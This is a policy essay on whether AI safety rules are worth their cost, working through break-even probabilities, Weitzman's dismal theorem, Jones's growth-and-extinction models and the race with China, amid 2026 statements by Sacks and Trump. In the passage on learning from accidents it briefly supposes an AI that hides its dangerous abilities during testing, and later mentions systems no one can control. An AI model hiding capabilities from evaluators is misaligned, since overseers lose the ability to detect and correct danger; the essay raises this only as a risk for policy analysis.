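The two sides are arguing partly about an AI accident far worse than any so far, which may never happen. Some defenders of the reply can be criticized for ignoring this tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, but others take the danger seriously and still oppose the rules.

David Sacks's position is hard to classify, but he seems to accept that AI makes hacking more dangerous while doubting the larger disasters. In his June 2026 interview with Fox Business, he called AI "the new climate change", an alleged catastrophe with "very little evidence to support it". In the same interview he described Anthropic's Mythos model as at the level of a cyber weapon, and said that if there was a problem, "we should do something about it". By September he was telling CBS News that the fear of AI was turning into a panic.

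Trump sounds more certain. *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (Erickson and Halpin, 2026) reports that in Ireland on 13 September he dismissed his critics' warnings as "things that won't happen". CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reports that soon afterwards he called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax. Yet in Ireland he also said "we could put guardrails", and *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics.

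### Four positions on catastrophe

These remarks mix together four different views:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe is close to zero.
2. Nobody knows the chance, so it should not guide policy.
3. The danger is real, but regulation would not reduce it.
4. The danger is real, but losing to China would be a worse catastrophe.

Only people who put the chance of a rare catastrophe close to zero treat it as negligible. Trump took this view in his "hoax" post, at least about extinction. He could be right, but it is a strong claim about a technology that changes every few months, and he offered no evidence for it.

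The view that an unknown risk should not guide policy is more common among people who write about AI law. *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025) dismisses the harm that precautionary rules target as "some theoretical future crime". But Thierer would also let Congress give federal testers more money and authority over frontier models, partly because state officials lack the classified intelligence that bears on AI safety. This suggests he thinks the testers could find real risks.

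Until some evidence arrives, a government that gives an unknown risk no weight acts as if the risk were zero. Sacks says he is open to evidence, which is reasonable for dangers that appear gradually but works badly if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, makes this objection. It recommends that the government watch for dangerous capabilities and plan its response in advance, so that it can act quickly without regulating everything beforehand.

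People who think regulation would not reduce the danger ought to favor some other way of reducing it. Sacks told a Politico event on 16 September that no new regulation was needed (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*), and he relies on liability instead. But liability is weakest when an accident costs more than the company owns.

The comparison with China gives great weight to tail risk, but for a disaster other than an AI disaster. Critics have noted that the comparison is politically useful. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration makes technological primacy a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous. This criticism is about how the argument is used, and the argument could still be a good one.

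Most speakers hold more than one of these views, which is reasonable. Someone might think that a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, that a proposed rule would prevent only a few of the possible accidents, and that delay does a lot of harm. None of these beliefs is extreme, and together they may justify rejecting the rule.

### The break-even probability

A simple formula shows how the beliefs combine. Suppose a safety rule costs the United States *c* months of its lead. Without the rule, the chance of a serious accident is *q*, and the accident would cost *L* months. The rule removes a share *r* of that chance. On average it therefore saves *q* × *r* × *L* months, and it pays off if

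*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the break-even probability, the chance of an accident above which the rule saves more than it costs. The inputs in the table below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Illustration | *c* (months) | *r* | *L* (months) | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate rule, two-year setback | 0.5 | 25% | 24 | 8.3% |
| Moderate rule, ten-year setback | 0.5 | 25% | 120 | 1.7% |
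| Slow approval process, two-year setback | 3 | 25% | 24 | 50% |
| Moderate rule that prevents little | 0.5 | 5% | 24 | 42% |
| Disclosure law that costs one day and prevents little | 0.03 | 5% | 24 | About 3% |

The delay and the probability have to cover the same period. If a rule causes a single delay of half a month and stays in force for ten years, *q* is the chance of an accident during those ten years. A chance of 8.3 percent over a decade is a little under 0.9 percent a year, which sounds much less alarming. If the rule causes another half-month delay every year, the 8.3 percent has to be an annual chance, and far fewer people would believe the risk is that high.

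The two sides disagree about every input. Sacks expects *c* to be large because he imagines models waiting in long queues, but the disclosure laws passed so far seem to cost the frontier companies almost nothing. Andrew Ng's phrase "safety theater" implies that *r* is close to zero. Nobody has measured *r* for any of the rules in dispute, so an advocate who assumes 25 percent is guessing.

The values of *L* come from the disaster argument. Egan and colleagues write that a panic could set American AI back years and that nuclear accidents derailed nuclear energy for decades, so 24 and 120 months are modest readings. But the US lead also depends on China's progress. If an American accident frightened China into slowing down as well, the United States would lose less of its lead than it lost in progress. The decline in reactor construction that CNAS cites was worldwide. But Beijing might find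 it easier than Washington to carry on despite a frightened public, so some of the damage would probably fall on the United States alone.

The accidents of 2026 suggest a much smaller *L*. They delayed some of one company's training by 25 days and reduced the national lead by less than that. If every accident reduced the lead by a full month, a rule with *c* of 0.5 and *r* of 25 percent would break even only if the country could expect two such accidents in the period without the rule. So the case for a rule with a high *c* depends on accidents much worse than any that have happened.

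A more realistic version adds up the expected losses from accidents of different sizes. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of losing half a month to a minor accident, a 5 percent chance of losing 24 months to a serious one, and a 0.5 percent chance of losing 120 months to a catastrophe. The expected losses are 0.25, 1.2 and 0.6 months, about 2.05 in total. A rule that cut each risk by a quarter would save about 0.51 months, just enough to justify a delay of half a month. If an official left out the catastrophe because half a percent sounded negligible, the saving would fall to 0.36 months and the rule would no longer seem justified. If the rule caused a delay of three months, it would be unjustified whether or not the official counted the catastrophe.

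### Leadership as a measure of harm

Months of lead are a strange measure of a disaster. An accident that killed 1,000 people without slowing any American lab would have an *L* of zero, so by the formula, preventing it would not be worth a day's delay. An accident that stopped AI research in every country equally would also leave the lead unchanged. The disaster argument uses this measure, presumably because it is aimed at people who care most about China, and therefore counts the victims only through their effect on the race.

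The formula can include them if months and lives are both converted into money. Let *V* be the value of a month of lead, and *H* the value of the deaths and other damage. The rule then pays off if

*q* × *r* × (*L* + *H*/*V*) > *c*.

American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). A one-month lead in AI has no agreed dollar value. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $6 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026, so $10 billion would be a generous estimate of its commercial value. Someone who thinks the lead has great military importance might choose $100 billion. The next table uses both values, with *c* at 0.5, *r* at 25 percent and *L* at 24.

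| Deaths in the accident | Break-even *q* if a month is worth $10 billion | Break-even *q* if a month is worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 5.9% | 8.0% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| All 340 million Americans | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

A disaster that kills ten thousand people changes the answer little, but one that kills a million changes it a great deal, and if extinction is possible, the value of the lead hardly matters. Counting people in other countries would lower the last row further. To reject the moderate rule, a supporter of the reply has to believe that the chance of extinction is below one in 17,000, that the rule would remove much less than a quarter of that chance, or that the delay would do some other very serious harm.

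One such harm is delayed medical progress. About 250,000 Americans die in an ordinary month. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a rule that delays this by half a month leads to about 12,500 more deaths. If there is also a 2 percent chance of an accident that kills a million people, and the rule removes a quarter of that chance, it saves 5,000 lives on average, which is fewer than are lost to the delay. If the accident would kill everyone in the country instead, the rule saves 1.7 million lives on average.

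The medical argument probably overstates the harm most rules would do. Delaying a chatbot's release by half a month is unlikely to delay every new drug by half a month, since clinical trials take years and a developer can give medical researchers early access. Still, anyone who judges rules by the number of lives at stake has to count deaths from delay as well as deaths from AI disasters.

### Why averages mislead

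In all these examples, someone supplied the probability of the worst case. There is no established probability for the worst case with AI, and the average loss may depend almost entirely on that number.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people, and that accidents ten times as deadly are always 20 times less likely. Accidents with 1,000 deaths add 10 to the expected number of deaths, those with 10,000 add 5, and those with 100,000 add 2.5. The worst cases add so little that an analyst can safely leave them out. But if accidents ten times as deadly are only five times less likely, the contributions keep doubling, from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and so on. Most of the average then comes from disasters that nobody has ever seen. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. A few quiet years provide almost no evidence about its average, because most of the loss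 comes in very rare years.

Sacks's comparison with climate change is useful here in a way he may not have intended, because climate economists have argued about this problem for years. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. Scientists have limited data on how much the planet will warm, so they are unsure of both the average and the spread of possible outcomes. Uncertainty about the spread makes the tail of the distribution heavier. Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that each further loss hurts more, without limit, as people approach having nothing. Under those conditions the expected loss is infinite, and cost-benefit analysis gives either no usable answer or one that depends mainly on where the economist cuts off the worst cases.

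The theorem directly challenges the view that an unknown probability should not guide policy. In Weitzman's model, knowing less makes the tail heavier and the case for precaution stronger. He thought the problem extended beyond the climate, and his list of comparable catastrophes included runaway computer systems.

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, argues that the result holds only if the tail of the probability distribution is heavy enough and people regard the approach of ruin as bad without limit. The second assumption implies that society would give up almost everything it has to remove a tiny chance of losing it all. Nobody behaves like that, since governments spend only modest sums on tracking asteroids and people accept a small risk of death when they drive to work. Nordhaus also pointed out that governments can cut emissions faster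 if they learn that warming is worse than expected.

For AI, the possibility of learning is the more important of his two objections, and it is a more defensible version of Sacks's "open to evidence". If small accidents reliably come before large ones, a country can start with light rules and tighten them when it sees trouble. The break-ins of 2026 look like such early warnings. But AI may leave less time to learn, because warming takes decades and a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people in a week. An AI that hid its dangerous abilities during testing would give no warning. Learning also helps only if governments act on what they learn, and someone who dismisses each warning as panic will not learn much from it.

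The other difficulty with Weitzman's approach is that people can use tiny probabilities of vast harm to justify anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells a story in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. An activist could do the same with AI by imagining a worse catastrophe each time an official finds the last one too improbable.

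This is a good objection to arguments that rest on infinite losses or on all the people who might ever live, but a weaker one to the tables above, where the loss cannot exceed the number of people alive. Shulman and Thornley make a similar distinction in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have argued for preventing catastrophes on behalf of future generations. Shulman and Thornley say that democratic governments cannot use this argument because it would require people today to accept extreme sacrifices. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to roads and medicines, is enough to justify spending much more on reducing catastrophic risk.

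The probabilities in the AI debate are also not always tiny. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They may be badly wrong, and people who work on a technology can exaggerate its power. But if an official thinks there is even a 5 percent chance that they are right to put the danger at 10 percent, the risk is still one in 200, far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

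### Jones's models of growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) tries to work out how much of this risk is worth taking, and when society should continue or stop rapid progress in AI. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year it runs. A planner who cares about everyone's well-being chooses how many years to run AI, then switches it off. After that, the danger ends and incomes stay at the level they have reached.

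The planner weighs another year of growth against the chance of losing everything. Jones measures what people would lose as the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This ratio is about 6 today and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra income. The planner should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 here.

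How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under log utility, a common assumption, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. The planner then chooses to run AI for 40 years, which raises incomes 55-fold but carries a 33 percent chance of human extinction.

Economists often assume that extra income loses its value faster than it does under log utility. If the parameter for this is raised from 1, its value under log utility, to 2, the planner switches AI off after about four and a half years, when incomes are 57 percent higher and the risk of extinction has reached about 4 percent. The planner stops this early because well-being now has a ceiling. On a scale where life today is worth 6, even infinite income could raise it only to 7, so there is little reason to risk the 6 for part of the remaining 1. If the annual risk of extinction is 2 percent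 instead of 1, the planner never switches AI on, whether the parameter is 1 or 2.

Jones also considers an AI that makes people live longer. If it halved death rates, a planner with the more cautious preferences would accept a one-time extinction risk of roughly a quarter or more, compared with a few percent if AI only raised incomes. The gain and the possible loss are then both years of life, so the declining value of extra money no longer limits how much risk the planner will accept.

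Supporters of the reply could fairly cite the last result and the one-in-three gamble as proof that a sensible society may accept a lot of danger for the sake of growth. But the model is not much help in judging safety rules, because Jones's planner chooses between running AI and stopping it. A safety rule keeps AI running, a little later and, if it works, with less danger. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* is closer to the real choice because it lets society pause deployment to work on safety, and lets the economy grow without AI. Houlden finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks, because a society that waits still gets richer.

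The models also leave out China. They assume one planner decides for the whole world, so no country can gain by racing ahead. So although they are a good guide to what humanity should want, they are a poor guide to what one country should do if its rival will not stop.

In a 2025 paper, Jones asks how much it would be worth spending to reduce the danger from AI. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP every year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. His full model supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year under most of the assumptions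 he tries, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

Those sums depend heavily on the inputs, which is a reason not to take any one figure literally. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, reports that the best level of spending is 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk over ten years is half of Jones's main assumption, and 5.9 percent if the measures remove a fifth of the risk instead of half. Giving weight to children and grandchildren raises the best level to 29.5 percent.

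Even the bottom of the range, one percent of the GDP projected for 2030, is $364 billion, nearly seven times the US Chamber of Commerce's estimate of what Colorado's law would cost if it applied nationwide. So the price of safety measures is unlikely to be a good reason for rejecting them, provided they work. However, Colorado's law was not aimed at catastrophes, and nobody knows how to usefully spend $364 billion a year on AI safety.

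Jones counts money, however, while the reply is about time. A country can often save time by spending money. Hiring more government testers would shorten any queue for testing, and paying for better security would not delay a release at all. Someone who fears both delay and disaster has good reason to want that spending, but it hardly comes up in the arguments over preemption.

### Losing to China as a catastrophe

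The strongest case for accepting the danger of an AI accident is that losing to China would also be a catastrophe. Sacks told Fox Business he was afraid the country would overreact and "hand this incredible technology to China". If a Chinese victory would be permanent and terrible, a small increase in its probability deserves the same attention as a small chance of extinction.

If a catastrophic accident has probability *q* and a rule removes a share *r* of that risk, the rule lowers the probability of an accident by *q* × *r*. If each lost month raises the chance of Chinese dominance by *k*, the *c* months lost to the rule raise it by *c* × *k*. When the two catastrophes are equally bad, the rule is worth having only if *q* × *r* is larger than *c* × *k*.

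Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent and the rule cuts it by a quarter, or half a percentage point. Suppose also that losing the whole of a seven-month lead would make Chinese dominance 20 percentage points more likely. Each month lost then adds almost three points, so a half-month delay caused by the rule adds about 1.4. The rule does more harm than good unless the catastrophe would be nearly three times as bad as Chinese dominance. Many people would say extinction is that much worse, since a country can recover from foreign domination, but they might not say the same of an accident that killed 100,000 people.

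So the argument can succeed on assumptions that are not absurd. But the 20 points are as doubtful as any estimate of extinction. For a short delay to produce a catastrophe, it has to let Chinese labs overtake American ones. The Chinese labs then have to stay ahead, although followers in the race have so far caught up. And the Chinese government has to use its better models to gain military or economic control over other countries, which would try to stop it.

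Some of the danger from losing the lead to China is better documented than the danger from AI itself. China's government censors its own citizens' chatbots and has openly planned to spread AI through its economy. Believing that it would use a powerful technology for its own ends doesn't require imagining a new kind of mind. There is much less evidence that a few months would be decisive. No strategic disaster followed when Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July 2026, but that is weak evidence about what would happen if China took a long lead, just as the break-ins of 2026 are weak evidence about an accident that kills thousands. An official who dismisses an AI catastrophe because it has never happened cannot consistently treat the danger of a Chinese lead as established.

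Pascal's mugging can also be used to argue against regulation. If losing to China would be infinitely bad, no delay is acceptable, and the government should forbid even the voluntary tests that Trump's order set up. But if extinction is also infinitely bad, the same reasoning requires the government to stop AI altogether. To get a usable answer, people have to treat both losses as finite and then argue about the probabilities.

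The two catastrophes are also connected. According to the disaster argument, an accident would help China overtake the United States, so someone who fears China most still has a reason to prevent accidents. Trump has suggested a link in the other direction, saying, as Superville and Tang report, that winning would help address the technology's risks. He could well be right, since a country that is comfortably ahead has time to stop and fix a dangerous model, and can use its best systems to find weaknesses before its rivals do. But it gets the first benefit only if it is willing to give up some of its lead, so a government that refuses to lose even a month cannot count on that lead to provide time for safety work.

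Winning the AI race would not help with an accident caused by the winner. If the danger comes from systems that no one can control, it matters little which country builds them first, except that one may be more careful than the other.

An agreement with China, which Coxon wanted, would change the calculation more than any improvement in the estimates. If both countries adopted the same tests and could check each other, neither would fall behind the other because of a month's delay. *c* would fall toward zero, and even a small chance of an accident would justify the rule. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, since each side could secretly train models, and the country that cheated might gain the dominance the other feared. At the start of October, Trump was unwilling to try. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned the idea down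 despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping.
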